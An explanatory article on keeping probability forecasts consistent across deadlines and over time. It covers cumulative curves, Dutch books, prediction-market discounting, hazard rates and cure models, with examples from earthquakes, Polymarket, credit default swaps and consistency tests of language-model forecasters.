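# Consistency of probability forecasts across different deadlines and as time passes

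## What a forecast with a deadline says

A deadline forecast is the probability that an event will happen by a stated date, such as a 30% chance that a certain volcano will erupt before 2040. Many professions depend on these forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives examples from medicine (how long a cancer patient will live), engineering (when a device will fail), lending, insurance and flood warning. People also make deadline forecasts about wars, recessions and new technologies, where there is much less data and the forecasts rest mostly on judgement.

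The probability a forecaster gives for an event happening by a certain date limits the probabilities they can give for earlier or later dates. It also limits how their forecast should change as time passes, even in a month without any news. A forecaster is consistent if their numbers respect both limits. If the numbers break either limit, the forecaster has made a mistake somewhere, and an observer can often show this before the outcome is known.

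### Arrival times and the cumulative curve

The unknown quantity in all these cases is a date. The arrival time, T, is the date on which the event first happens. The event may never happen, so "never" has to count as one of the possible values of T. A deadline forecast for the date t is then the probability that T falls on or before t, and the cumulative curve collects these probabilities for every date:

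F(t) = P(T ≤ t).

The survival probability, 1 − F(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by t. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often death, but it also applies to welcome events.

Hardly anyone writes down a whole curve. Forecasters usually give a few points on it as nested horizons, which are several deadlines for one event, with each later window containing the earlier ones. In an invented example, a particular technological breakthrough has not happened yet and could come on any day. On 1 January 2027, a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029 and 60% by the end of 2034.

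| Deadline | Cumulative curve F(t) | Survival probability | Window since the previous deadline | Probability of that window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | 10% | 90% | 2027 | 10% |
| 31 December 2029 | 30% | 70% | 2028–2029 | 20% |
| 31 December 2034 | 60% | 40% | 2030–2034 | 30% |
| None | – | – | Later or never | 40% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction. The probability that the event happens after date a and no later than date b is F(b) − F(a), so the probability for the years 2030 to 2034 is 60% − 30% = 30%. The four entries cover every possibility and add up to 100%.

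The 30% for 2030–2034 is the forecast made in January 2027. If the breakthrough has still not come by 1 January 2030, and there is no other news, the forecaster should raise that figure to about 43% (30/70), because the 30% assigned to earlier years has been ruled out. Probabilities like this, which assume the event has not happened so far, lead to the hazard rate, which is the rate at which the event is expected to happen at a given moment if it has not happened yet.

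Someone who is sure that the breakthrough will come in 2036 and someone who thinks it impossible would both put their probability in the bottom row. Combining such different beliefs is often unavoidable. Taggart and colleagues describe a flood service that predicts river heights for the next 168 hours. If the predicted height stays below the flood threshold throughout, the service can conclude only that any flood will come later. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, likewise use a single value of T for every case in which the event comes at the end of the forecasting period, afterwards or never.

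Some surveys take the opposite course and ask separately whether an event will happen and when. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is an example. Its subject is artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined, roughly, as an AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's own panel would agree that such a system exists. Supposing that this happens, the experts' median answers put a 25% chance on its happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To turn these into deadline forecasts one has to multiply by the 80%, which gives 20%, 40% and 60%. A reader who takes "50% by 2050" for a deadline forecast is therefore ten points too high. (The products are themselves only a rough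 picture of opinion, since the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.)

On the prediction market Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens by a deadline, so the price is roughly a probability. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, studied sets of contracts that differ only in their deadlines. On 21 February 2026, contracts on a US strike against Iran traded at 0.20 for a strike by 28 February, 0.63 for 31 March and 0.75 for 31 December. These prices imply a 43% chance that the strike would come in March and a 25% chance of no strike by the end of the year. They also imply that, if a strike was coming in 2026 at all, the chance of its coming by the end of February was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. The strike came on 28 February. The 0.20 price alone would have suggested that traders doubted there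 would be a strike, when they mostly doubted that it would come so soon.

That pattern seems to be common. Across 282 such sets of contracts, Fan and colleagues estimate that roughly 13% of the information in prices was about when the event would happen, and the rest was about whether it would happen at all. The exact share is unreliable because the contracts came from only 45 conflicts and similar storylines, and the uncertainty range for the timing part includes zero.

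### "By 2030", "during 2030" and "within the next five years"

These phrases sound close enough that people swap them in conversation, but they pick out different stretches of the curve. To put numbers on them, suppose that the invented forecaster spreads the 30% for 2030–2034 evenly, at six points a year. (Nothing in the three stated numbers requires this.)

A forecast for "by 2030" is the height of the curve at one date, but the phrase is ambiguous. The probability is 30% if it means before 2030 begins and 36% if it means by the end of 2030. A forecast for "during 2030" is the difference between those two heights, 6%. "Within the next five years", said on 1 January 2027, means by the end of 2031, for which the probability is 42%. Said a year later, it means by the end of 2032.

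The moving window causes the most trouble in practice, because successive forecasts look like updates on the same event. For example, a Japanese government panel publishes the probability of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake within the next 30 years along the Nankai Trough, an ocean trench off the Pacific coast. The panel recalculates the figure every January to allow for the passage of time. It was 60 to 70% in 2013, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (Kyodo News, 2025) reports that the panel raised it to about 80% in January 2025, from a range of 70 to 80% that had stood since 2018. But the 2013 window closes in 2043 and the 2025 window in 2055, so the two figures are probabilities of different events.

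If every year carried the same risk, the probability of an earthquake in the next 30 years would stay the same as time passed, while the probability of one by a fixed date would shrink with each quiet year, a decline called time decay. The Japanese figure rose because, in the panel's model, strain has been building up between two plates since the last rupture, so an earthquake is more likely in each later window. Later in 2025, the panel replaced its single figure with two, "approximately 60-90% or higher" and 20 to 50%, which came from different models. JST states explicitly that no new movement of the crust prompted the revision, which came from a change of method. A published probability can change because time has passed, the model has changed or the world has changed, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

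Fixed dates remove at least the first of these confusions. The *Question Approval Checklist* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, says question writers should give absolute dates, because many questions stay open for years and a later reader may struggle to work out what "in the next 100 years" meant.

### Which events have an uncertain arrival time

An election is a scheduled event. The probability that a candidate has won is zero for any deadline before polling day and equals the forecaster's estimate of the candidate's chance for any later deadline, so the cumulative curve is a single step. Weeks without a result before the vote are not evidence against the candidate, since no result could have come in those weeks. An unscheduled event can happen at any time in a window, so its curve climbs gradually. Hoga and Lehmann class next quarter's economic growth and tomorrow's rainfall as scheduled,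 and floods, volcanic eruptions, insolvencies, wars and technological breakthroughs as unscheduled. They think that forecasting research has mostly dealt with scheduled events and has neglected the difference.

Some cases fall in between. In a best-of-three contest, one of Hoga and Lehmann's examples, a player who has won the first match can win the series in the second or the third, so the curve has two steps. A rocket launch may slip by months, but its chance of success hardly depends on the day, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* treat it separately for that reason. Some unscheduled events can become impossible before the deadline. For example, a particular person may succeed a company's chief executive at almost any time until the company appoints somebody else, after which T is "never".

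Fan and colleagues compared scheduled and unscheduled events. For each unscheduled geopolitical event that happened, such as a strike or ceasefire, they took the most heavily traded of the contracts that eventually paid out and checked whether its price was at least 0.5 one day before the first public report. It was for 109 of 193 events, or 56%. The same was true for all 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders know in advance. I would not attribute the whole gap to scheduling.

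Central banks tend to signal their decisions, while armies try to hide planned strikes. Still, the deadline clearly mattered. Among the geopolitical contracts, the median price one day before the event was 0.10 when the deadline was within a day after the event, and 0.78 when it was at least 90 days after.

Forecasts with dates also differ in whether the outcome can be undone. The Metaculus guidelines offer two model wordings, one for the value of some quantity "on January 1, 2040" and one for whether something happens "before January 1, 2040". Only the second concerns an event with an arrival time. If two countries sign a ceasefire in May, they have signed one by 30 June even if it later collapses. Whether a ceasefire is in force on 30 June is a question about a state, which can reverse. A forecaster could sensibly give 50% for a ceasefire being in force at the end of June and 35% for one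 being in force at the end of December. Giving the same probabilities for signing by those dates would be an error, because a ceasefire signed by the end of June has also been signed by the end of December.

A forecaster can often turn a reversible state into a one-time event by asking when it first occurs. River levels rise and fall, but Taggart and colleagues define their flood event as the first time the river exceeds the major flood threshold, which has a single date even after the water goes down.

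### Why check forecasts against each other

The main advantage of such checks is that nobody has to wait for the outcome. For a deadline decades away, they may be the only practical way to test a forecaster. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied them to AI systems whose answers people cannot yet verify, and found that the language model GPT-4 gave sets of forecasts that rose and fell where logic allowed movement in only one direction. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten logical checks on a range of AI forecasters and found that the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. The link was strong for some checks and weak for others, and correcting a forecaster's inconsistencies did not make it more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent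 Accurate Forecasts*, describe AI forecasting systems as competitive with human experts but still prone to contradict themselves, commonly because users ask each question separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three language models on related questions in separate chats, and for almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the answers were inconsistent. When the questions came in one chat, the best of the three models was inconsistent in only one of thirty scenarios. A person who answers one deadline question in March and another in June, without looking back at the first answer, is in much the same position as a model asked in separate chats.

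## Rules that link probabilities for different deadlines

### Why a later deadline cannot have a lower probability

If the invented forecaster's breakthrough comes in March 2029, it has happened by the end of 2029, and it has also happened by the end of 2034. It cannot meet the earlier deadline and miss the later one. The only way the two deadlines can come apart is for the breakthrough to arrive between them. For any date s and a later date t, this gives

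F(t) = F(s) + P(s < T ≤ t).

The last term is a probability, so it cannot be negative, and F(t) must be at least as large as F(s). The cumulative curve is therefore monotonic, meaning that it never falls as the deadline moves later. This argument assumes only that once the event has happened, it will always have happened, so it holds for earthquakes, wars and inventions, however little the forecaster knows about them.

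A forecaster who breaks the rule can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster keeps the 30% for the end of 2029 but gives 25%, instead of 60%, for the end of 2034. One ticket pays $100 if the breakthrough comes by the end of 2029, and another pays $100 if it comes by the end of 2034. At the forecaster's probabilities, the tickets are worth $30 and $25, so the forecaster should be willing to buy or sell at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster the 2029 ticket for $30 and buys the 2034 ticket from the forecaster for $25, which leaves the forecaster $5 down before any payout.

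| When the breakthrough comes | 2029 ticket, which the forecaster bought | 2034 ticket, which the forecaster sold | Forecaster's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | Receives $100 | Pays $100 | −$5 |
| 2030–2034 | Receives nothing | Pays $100 | −$105 |
| Later or never | Receives nothing | Pays nothing | −$5 |

At the original probabilities of 30% and 60%, the same two trades would give the forecaster a net $30 up front. The trader would profit only if the breakthrough came between 2030 and 2034, so the trades would be an ordinary bet.

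Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The argument assumes that the forecaster will take either side of a bet at the stated price, which few people would do in practice. But the probabilities are flawed even if nobody bets, because they still imply a guaranteed loss. The argument also assumes that a dollar paid years from now is worth as much as a dollar today. That is false in real prediction markets, and the difference distorts prices.

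A breach shows that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives 40% to a broad event and 50% to a narrower event contained in it. The obvious repair is to average the two and give both events 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% for the broad event and 40% for the narrower one, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for the broad event was already correct and the repair makes it wrong.

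### The windows between deadlines

Forecasts of 30% by the end of 2029 and 25% by the end of 2034 imply a probability of −5% for the period between those dates. Giving the later deadline a lower probability is therefore the same error as giving that period a negative probability.

The probabilities for the windows also cannot add up to more than 100%, because the event can happen for the first time in only one of them. Deadline forecasts that never fall as the deadline gets later, and never exceed 100%, satisfy this condition automatically, because the window probabilities add up to the forecast for the last deadline (10% + 20% + 30% = 60% in the example). It is much easier to break the condition when forecasting each window directly. A forecaster might say 25% for 2027, 35% for 2028–2029 and 45% for 2030–2034. Each figure looks reasonable, but together they add up to 105%. A trader could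 sell this forecaster a $100 ticket on each window for a total of $105 and owe at most $100, since no more than one ticket can pay out.

Forecasts for a series of deadlines are logically consistent as long as they stay between 0% and 100% and never fall as the deadline gets later. Any such list describes a possible set of beliefs about when, if ever, the event will happen, so criticising it requires knowledge of the event.

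The ordering rule becomes more demanding when a forecast covers several events at once. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, applies it to forecasts of how many borrowers in a group will default by each date. Once at least two borrowers have defaulted, that stays true, so the probability of at least two defaults must not fall as the date moves later. The same goes for at least one, at least three and so on.

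Palaisti gives an example with three borrowers. The forecast for the first date is that exactly two will have defaulted. The forecast for the second date gives a 40% chance that only one has defaulted and a 60% chance that all three have. The expected number of defaults rises from 2 to 2.2, so checking the average reveals no error. Yet the probability of at least two defaults drops from 100% to 60%, which is impossible.

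Lenders could run into this problem if, separately for each date, they use one model to estimate each borrower's risk and another to estimate the tendency of borrowers to default together. For a standard model in which one shared factor, such as the state of the economy, affects all borrowers equally, Palaisti proves that it is enough to check that the probability of no defaults does not rise at later dates and that the probability that everyone defaults does not fall. The paper uses constructed examples rather than actual loan books, so it doesn't measure how often lenders make the mistake.

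### Apparent breaches that are not errors

A probability can reasonably be lower for a later date, most clearly when it concerns a state that can reverse, such as a ceasefire being in force. In lending, Palaisti separates cumulative default, which counts everyone who has ever defaulted, from current delinquency, which a borrower can cure by catching up on payments. A borrower may well be more likely to be behind on 1 June than on the following 1 December.

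Differences in wording are harder to spot. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question from their dataset whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but whose detailed criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. Under those criteria, a forecaster who gave this question 10% and a landing by June 2030 8% would be consistent. Anyone who read only the title would think the forecaster had broken the rule.

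In prediction markets, who decides the outcome also matters. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) lists the arrangements on ten platforms. Polymarket allows two hours to challenge a proposed outcome and has a process for disputes. Kalshi leaves the decision to a review committee, and on PredictIt the company that runs the market decides. A June contract on one platform and a December contract on another are therefore bets on slightly different things, and the December one could be cheaper because traders expect a stricter ruling.

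The rule also applies only to forecasts made at the same time with the same information. If in January the invented forecaster says 30% for the end of 2029, and in June, after a key experiment fails, says 25% for the end of 2034, the forecasts don't contradict each other because the January figure is out of date. Market prices can also be out of date, since the last trade in a rarely traded contract may have come before the latest news. When Fan and colleagues compared Polymarket contracts with different deadlines, they left out any that had not traded in the previous three days.

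Averages can also mislead, because they can fall from an earlier deadline to a later one even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose one respondent gives 50% for 2029 and 70% for 2034, and a second gives 10% and 20%. If the first respondent skips the 2034 question, the survey will report an average of 30% for 2029 and 20% for 2034. If the same people answer both questions, and each gives the later deadline a probability at least as high as the earlier one, the mean and median will also be at least as high for the later deadline. But averages can be in order even when many respondents' answers are not, so an ordering check should look at individual answers.

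### Forecasts that pass and are still implausible

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a ruler will fall within three months and a 41% chance that he will fall within six. The average answers in an experiment about Syria's president Bashar al-Assad were close to these. The forecasts satisfy the rule because the longer deadline has the higher probability.

A forecaster who gives a ruler a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six leaves only a 1% chance that he falls in months four to six. The ruler has a 60% chance of surviving the first three months, so if he does survive them, his chance of falling in the next three is 1/60, or less than 2%, down from 40% in the first three. If the risk had stayed the same, the six-month figure would have been 64%, which is the original 40% plus 40% of the remaining 60%.

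Forecasts of 40% and 41% could make sense if, for example, a rebel army were besieging the capital and would run out of supplies in three months. Without a reason like that, the hazard rate should not drop sharply on the day of the first deadline.

No Dutch book is available at these prices. A trader who buys the six-month ticket for $41 and sells the three-month ticket for $40 gains $99 if the ruler falls in months four to six, which looks like a bargain, but loses $1 otherwise. Paleka and colleagues connect ordering checks with scope insensitivity, people's tendency to adjust their judgements too little when the size of what they are judging changes. The ordering check cannot detect the most extreme form of this, because a forecaster who answers 50% for every question and deadline passes.

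### Ordering checks on AI forecasters

Much of the recent testing has been on language models, because researchers can ask them thousands of related questions separately. For an early test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr asked two OpenAI models 50 questions, each for the years 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The models had to predict quantities, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who would have climbed Everest by each year, rather than probabilities. The same logic applies, since everyone who has climbed Everest by 2028 has also climbed it by 2032.

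The researchers scored each set of five answers from 0 (perfect order) to 1 (exactly reversed) and counted anything above 0.2 as a strong violation. This threshold was fairly lenient, since five different answers with only two neighbouring years swapped would score 0.05. Even so, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. Occasional stray replies are unlikely to explain this, because each answer was already the median of at least three runs.

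The following year, Paleka and colleagues tested probabilities instead of quantities. One of their checks takes two events, the first of which implies the second, and tests whether the model gives the first a higher probability. Nested horizons are a special case. They measure how bad a violation is by the profit a trader could guarantee against a hypothetical bookmaker who starts with the model's probabilities as prices and adjusts them as people trade. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed on 27% of the pairs based on questions from forecasting sites and 18% of those based on news articles.

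Those failure rates exclude small errors. On the scale used, 50% for an early deadline and 40% for a later one barely counts as a failure. The 30% and 25% in the betting example would pass, although they guarantee a loss. Some tolerance is sensible because a model's answer varies a little each time, but a low failure rate therefore doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent.

Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it to forecast chains of events in which each event implied the next. Its forecast for an event exceeded its forecast for the next event in the chain by an average of 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. They then compared several ways of correcting these errors and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, to check whether the corrections also improved accuracy.

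| Method | Change in the size of ordering errors | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs of the forecaster | −53% | −6.6% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model without special training to reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
| Train a model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −83% | −9.3% |

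Averaging ten runs halved the errors, which suggests that much of the error was random variation. Two methods put all the forecasts in the correct order, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model left some errors but improved accuracy the most. When the researchers withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. This fits their example of the 40% and 50%, where the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which is wrong, but the reasons behind them may be.

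Prediction markets do much better on this test. Fan and colleagues had 12,573 daily sets of Polymarket prices, each for the same event with different deadlines. A later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one in only 0.6% of them. One would expect this, because traders can profit from a breach by buying the later contract and selling the earlier one, which pushes the prices back into order.

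### When market prices are not quite probabilities

Prices in the right order can still be poor estimates of probabilities, especially for distant deadlines. A trader who buys a contract on Polymarket usually has money tied up in it until the platform formally settles the outcome. That money could have earned a return elsewhere, so a contract certain to pay $1 in a year's time is worth less than $1 today. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, call this settlement discounting, and they write the price as

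price = probability × D(τ),

where τ is the time until the contract pays out and D(τ) is a discount factor, equal to 1 if there is no discount and smaller the longer the wait.

One example is the Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the "no" side traded at about $0.96. This price more likely reflected the return traders required than a 4% chance of the Second Coming within the year. Buying "no" would earn about 4.2% but lock up the money for most of the year, and probably few people thought this worth doing for less.

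To estimate the discount more generally, Gebele and Matthes looked for contracts in which one side's price stayed at $0.90 or more for at least seven days and did not later collapse. For each length of time left until settlement, they took the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt about the outcome. The average implied return was between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how far below the highest price they set the cutoff. Any remaining doubt about the outcome would make these figures too high.

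Near-certain contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting for the discount on delayed payouts removed between 48% and 88% of that growth. Much of the apparent excess of caution about distant events therefore seems to be the cost of waiting for the money.

Discounting can even make a contract with a later deadline cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. Suppose that traders give an event a 98% chance of happening within one year and a 98.5% chance within two, that each contract holds their money until its own deadline, and that they want a return of 4% a year. The one-year contract will trade at about $0.94 and the two-year contract at about $0.91. Read as probabilities, these prices would be inconsistent. A trader could buy the two-year contract and bet against the one-year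 contract for about $0.97 in total, and be guaranteed at least $1 back. But the payment may take two years to arrive, and a gain of 3% over two years is worse than 4% a year elsewhere. The Dutch book argument fails here because it assumes that money now and money later are worth the same.

A reversal like this should be uncommon for unscheduled events. Polymarket settles contracts once the event has happened, without waiting for the deadline. For example, the US strike on Iran in February 2026 settled every contract that was still open on it, including the one for 31 December. Traders who bet against an event do have to wait until the deadline, so the discount falls mainly on the "no" side. Since the prices of "yes" and "no" add up to about a dollar, this discount makes the "yes" price too high.

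This distorts the spacing between deadlines. If every trader thought an event impossible and wanted a 4% annual return, "no" would trade at about $0.96 for a one-year deadline and $0.92 for a two-year deadline, leaving "yes" at $0.04 and $0.08. A reader who took these prices for probabilities would see no inconsistency and would conclude that the event had a 4% chance of happening in each year.

For deadlines within a month or so, the problem is small enough to ignore. When Gebele and Matthes corrected prices for the discount, their measure of the mismatch between prices and outcomes fell by about 1% for contracts within 30 days of settlement, but by 20% for those more than 180 days away. The size of the discount also depends on the platform. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders have tied up, and its near-certain contracts trade closer to $1 than Polymarket's. The platforms also differ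 in their users and fees, so interest may not fully explain the difference.

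## Reading hazard rates off dated probabilities

The invented forecaster gives the breakthrough a 20% chance of coming in 2028–2029 and a 30% chance in 2030–2034. The second window has the higher probability, but it is also longer, and the breakthrough can come then only if it has not come earlier. The hazard rate adjusts for both, so it can show whether the forecaster expects the risk to grow or shrink over the years.

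### What the hazard rate measures

The simplest version divides the future into years. The hazard for year k is the probability that the event happens in that year, assuming that it has not happened before:

hₖ = P(T falls in year k | T does not fall in an earlier year).

If the event has still not happened after n years, it must have failed to happen in each of them, so the survival probability is a product:

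1 − F(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

With a hazard of 10% every year, the survival probability after three years is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the cumulative probability of the event is 27.1%. Adding the three hazards would give 30%, which is too high because each year's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened.

Engineers can estimate a product's hazard rate by counting failures. In *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the estimate for the thirteenth month of a product's life is the number of units that fail in that month divided by the number that survived the first twelve. There are no such counts for a one-off breakthrough, so its hazard rate describes what a forecaster believes and has to be calculated from the forecaster's stated probabilities.

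Yearly hazards are awkward when deadlines are weeks apart or fall in the middle of a year. Making the periods shorter and shorter leads to a rate at a single moment,

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)),

where f(t) is the slope of the cumulative curve at t. NIST compares this to a car's speedometer, which gives the speed now and may give a different one a moment later.

The link back to deadline forecasts takes two steps. The natural logarithm of the survival probability, ln(1 − F(t)), has the slope −f(t)/(1 − F(t)), which is the hazard rate with a minus sign. Adding up the hazard rate from today, when F is zero, to the date t therefore gives a total of −ln(1 − F(t)). This total is the cumulative hazard, H(t), and rearranging gives

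F(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

A hazard rate is a rate per year, so it can be higher than 100%. A constant rate of 100% a year gives a 63% chance of the event within one year. When the rate is low, it is nearly equal to the one-year probability. For example, a rate of 2% a year gives a 1.98% chance.

### The procedure

A few deadline forecasts cannot determine a hazard rate for every moment. The usual solution is to assume that the rate is constant between consecutive deadlines, which leaves one unknown per window. For neighbouring deadlines a and b, the calculation is as follows.

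1. Subtract F(a) from F(b) and divide by 1 − F(a). The result, q, is the probability that the event happens in the window if it has not happened by a.
2. Take −ln(1 − q), which is the cumulative hazard over the window.
3. Divide by the number of years between a and b.

For the first window, a is the day of the forecast and F(a) is zero.

| Window | F at the end | Conditional probability, q | −ln(1 − q) | Years | Hazard rate |
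|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10/100 = 10.0% | 0.105 | 1 | 10.5% a year |
| 2028–2029 | 30% | 20/90 = 22.2% | 0.251 | 2 | 12.6% a year |
| 2030–2034 | 60% | 30/70 = 42.9% | 0.560 | 5 | 11.2% a year |

Dividing 42.9% by five, without taking the logarithm, understates the annual risk. It gives 8.6% a year, which compounds to only a 36% chance over five years.

The three rates are close together, and I would not treat the small peak in the middle as meaningful. A constant hazard of 11.5% a year gives probabilities of 10.9%, 29.2% and 60.1% for the three deadlines, so a forecaster who believed in that hazard and rounded to the nearest ten points would have given the stated numbers.

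An ordering error, such as a lower probability for 2034 than for 2029, shows up in this procedure as a negative hazard.

Analysts in credit markets have long used the same method to read default rates off contracts of different lengths. A credit default swap insures a lender against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular premium until the contract ends or the borrower defaults, and after a default the seller covers the loss. *On the Range of Admissible Term Structures* (Cousin and Niang, 2014) describes the 3-, 5-, 7- and 10-year contracts as the ones that trade readily. An analyst first finds the hazard rate that makes the premiums on the three-year contract worth as much as its expected payout. The analyst then keeps that rate for the first three years, finds the rate for years four and five that does the same for the five-year contract, and repeats the step for the longer contracts.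 This is known as bootstrapping. *Affine term structure models* (2019) applies it to the car maker Ford and describes the assumption of a constant hazard rate between contract lengths as market practice.

Bootstrapping from premiums rather than probabilities also requires the share of the loan that the lender would lose in a default. If the hazard is constant, the yearly premium is roughly the hazard times that share. A premium of 1.2% a year on a loan that would lose 60% of its value in a default implies a hazard of about 2% a year. Sellers also want compensation for taking on risk, so the hazard implied by prices is usually higher than the rate at which firms actually default.

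### What the shape of the curve says about the world

A flat hazard curve means that the risk stays constant over time. If the event has not happened after ten years, it is as likely to happen in the eleventh year as it was in the first. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a measure of how early information leaks into prediction-market prices. It uses a flat hazard curve as its baseline because a flat curve needs only one number and assumes nothing about when in the window the event will happen.

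Under a flat hazard, each year has a lower probability than the one before, though people often confuse a flat hazard with an equal probability for every year. At a hazard of 10% a year in discrete time, the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first year, 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third, because the hazard applies only if the event hasn't already happened. If the event instead has a 20% chance of happening in each of the next three five-year periods, the probabilities conditional on it not having happened earlier are 20%, 25% and 33%, so the hazard is rising.

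A rising hazard rate suits events that need something to build up first, such as strain along the Nankai Trough or wear in a machine. One example in NIST's handbook is a fuel pump that runs for 800 hours a year and has about a 30% chance of failing within five years. Under the handbook's model, its hazard rate rises from about 3% in the first year to 10% in the fifth. For a technology, a rising rate could mean the forecaster thinks important components are still missing.

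Falling hazard curves are typical of a crisis. On 21 February 2026, for example, Polymarket priced a US strike on Iran at 0.20 by the end of February, 0.63 by the end of March and 0.75 by the end of the year. Fan and colleagues assume a constant daily hazard between deadlines, which is the procedure above with days in place of years. Applied to these prices, it gives hazards of about 3.2% a day for the first week, 2.5% a day for March and 0.14% a day for the rest of the year. Traders seem to have thought that the confrontation would probably calm down if there was no strike by the end of March.

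Baker and Capponi (2026), in *Multi-Credit Calibration via Elastically Stopped Lévy Processes*, study the equivalent pattern in credit default swaps, where insuring against a firm's default for a short period can cost more per year than insuring against it for a long one. These inversions are rare, and occur mostly among firms with very poor credit ratings and disproportionately often before a bankruptcy. They arise because a firm that survives an acute crisis has better prospects afterwards. A model in which a firm's distress can only increase therefore cannot produce them.

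A curve can also rise and then fall. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (last updated in October 2026), argues for this shape for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The computing power available for AI is tripling every year, and the research workforce is also growing quickly. The article argues that a breakthrough is most likely while these inputs are growing fastest, and that they probably cannot keep growing at this pace much beyond 2030. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity, power stations take years to build, and the supply of researchers is limited. If AI cannot contribute substantially to AI research by 2028–2032, the article expects the yearly chance of reaching that point to drop considerably.

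80,000 Hours very roughly puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that still arrives before 2036, and 30% on everything else, assuming no major pause. If "the next few years" means by the end of 2029, the hazard is about 16% a year until then and 12% a year from 2030 to 2035. It would have to fall much further after that to fit the article's slowest scenario, in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. If it stayed at 12% a year, transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2045 in about two thirds of the remaining 30% of cases.

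The argument for the fall in the hazard rate seems to me stronger than the numbers. According to the article, each of the three percentages could easily move by 25 points from one day to the next. Moving 25 points from the first group to the second would give a hazard of 5% a year up to 2029 and 17% afterwards, a rise instead of a fall. The bottlenecks are also less certain than they look because, as the article acknowledges, AI companies earning trillions of dollars could pay for many more factories and power stations.

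### How a chance of "never" lowers later hazards

Some events may be impossible, or may become impossible before they happen. Medical statisticians handle this with cure models, which divide patients into those who will eventually have the event, such as a relapse, and those who never will. According to *Continuously updated estimation of conditional hazard functions* (2025), economists call these split population models and reliability engineers call them limited-failure population models. The formula in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) is

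S(t) = (1 − p) + p·Sᵤ(t),

where S(t) is the overall survival probability, p is the probability that the event will happen eventually, and Sᵤ(t) is the survival probability if it will.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a constant hazard of 10% a year. The overall hazard starts at 5%, then falls to 2.7% after ten years without the event and below 0.5% after thirty. It falls because the longer nothing happens, the less likely it is that the event is possible, even though the hazard if it is possible stays at 10%. *Statistical Inference on the Cure Time* (2020) describes a similar pattern in patients, whose extra risk from the disease falls to zero when some of them are cured.

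This makes a flat curve harder to interpret. The invented forecaster leaves 40% for "later or never". Suppose 25 of those 40 points are for "never". Running the procedure on the other 75 points gives hazards of about 14%, 18% and 22% a year. The forecaster could therefore believe that the technology, if it is possible at all, is getting steadily closer, and still give numbers with a nearly flat overall hazard. A reader cannot tell from the three deadline forecasts whether the forecaster holds this view or believes the risk is constant.

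Leaving out cases in which the event never happens produces hazard rates that are far too high. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) fitted a constant hazard to military and geopolitical contracts and found a half-life of 2.9 days, equivalent to about 24% a day. But the sample contained only contracts whose event did happen, so the estimate describes how quickly such events happen if they happen at all. Applying it to a new contract without first allowing for the chance of "never" would badly overestimate the risk.

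### What a few deadlines leave open

The probability for each deadline fixes the total hazard up to that date, and therefore the average hazard over each window between deadlines, but not how the hazard varies within a window. The 30% for 2030–2034 could be spread over the five years or could all fall in a single month in 2032 when the results of a decisive experiment are published. In the second case, the hazard would be about 670% a year during that month and zero for the rest of the window.

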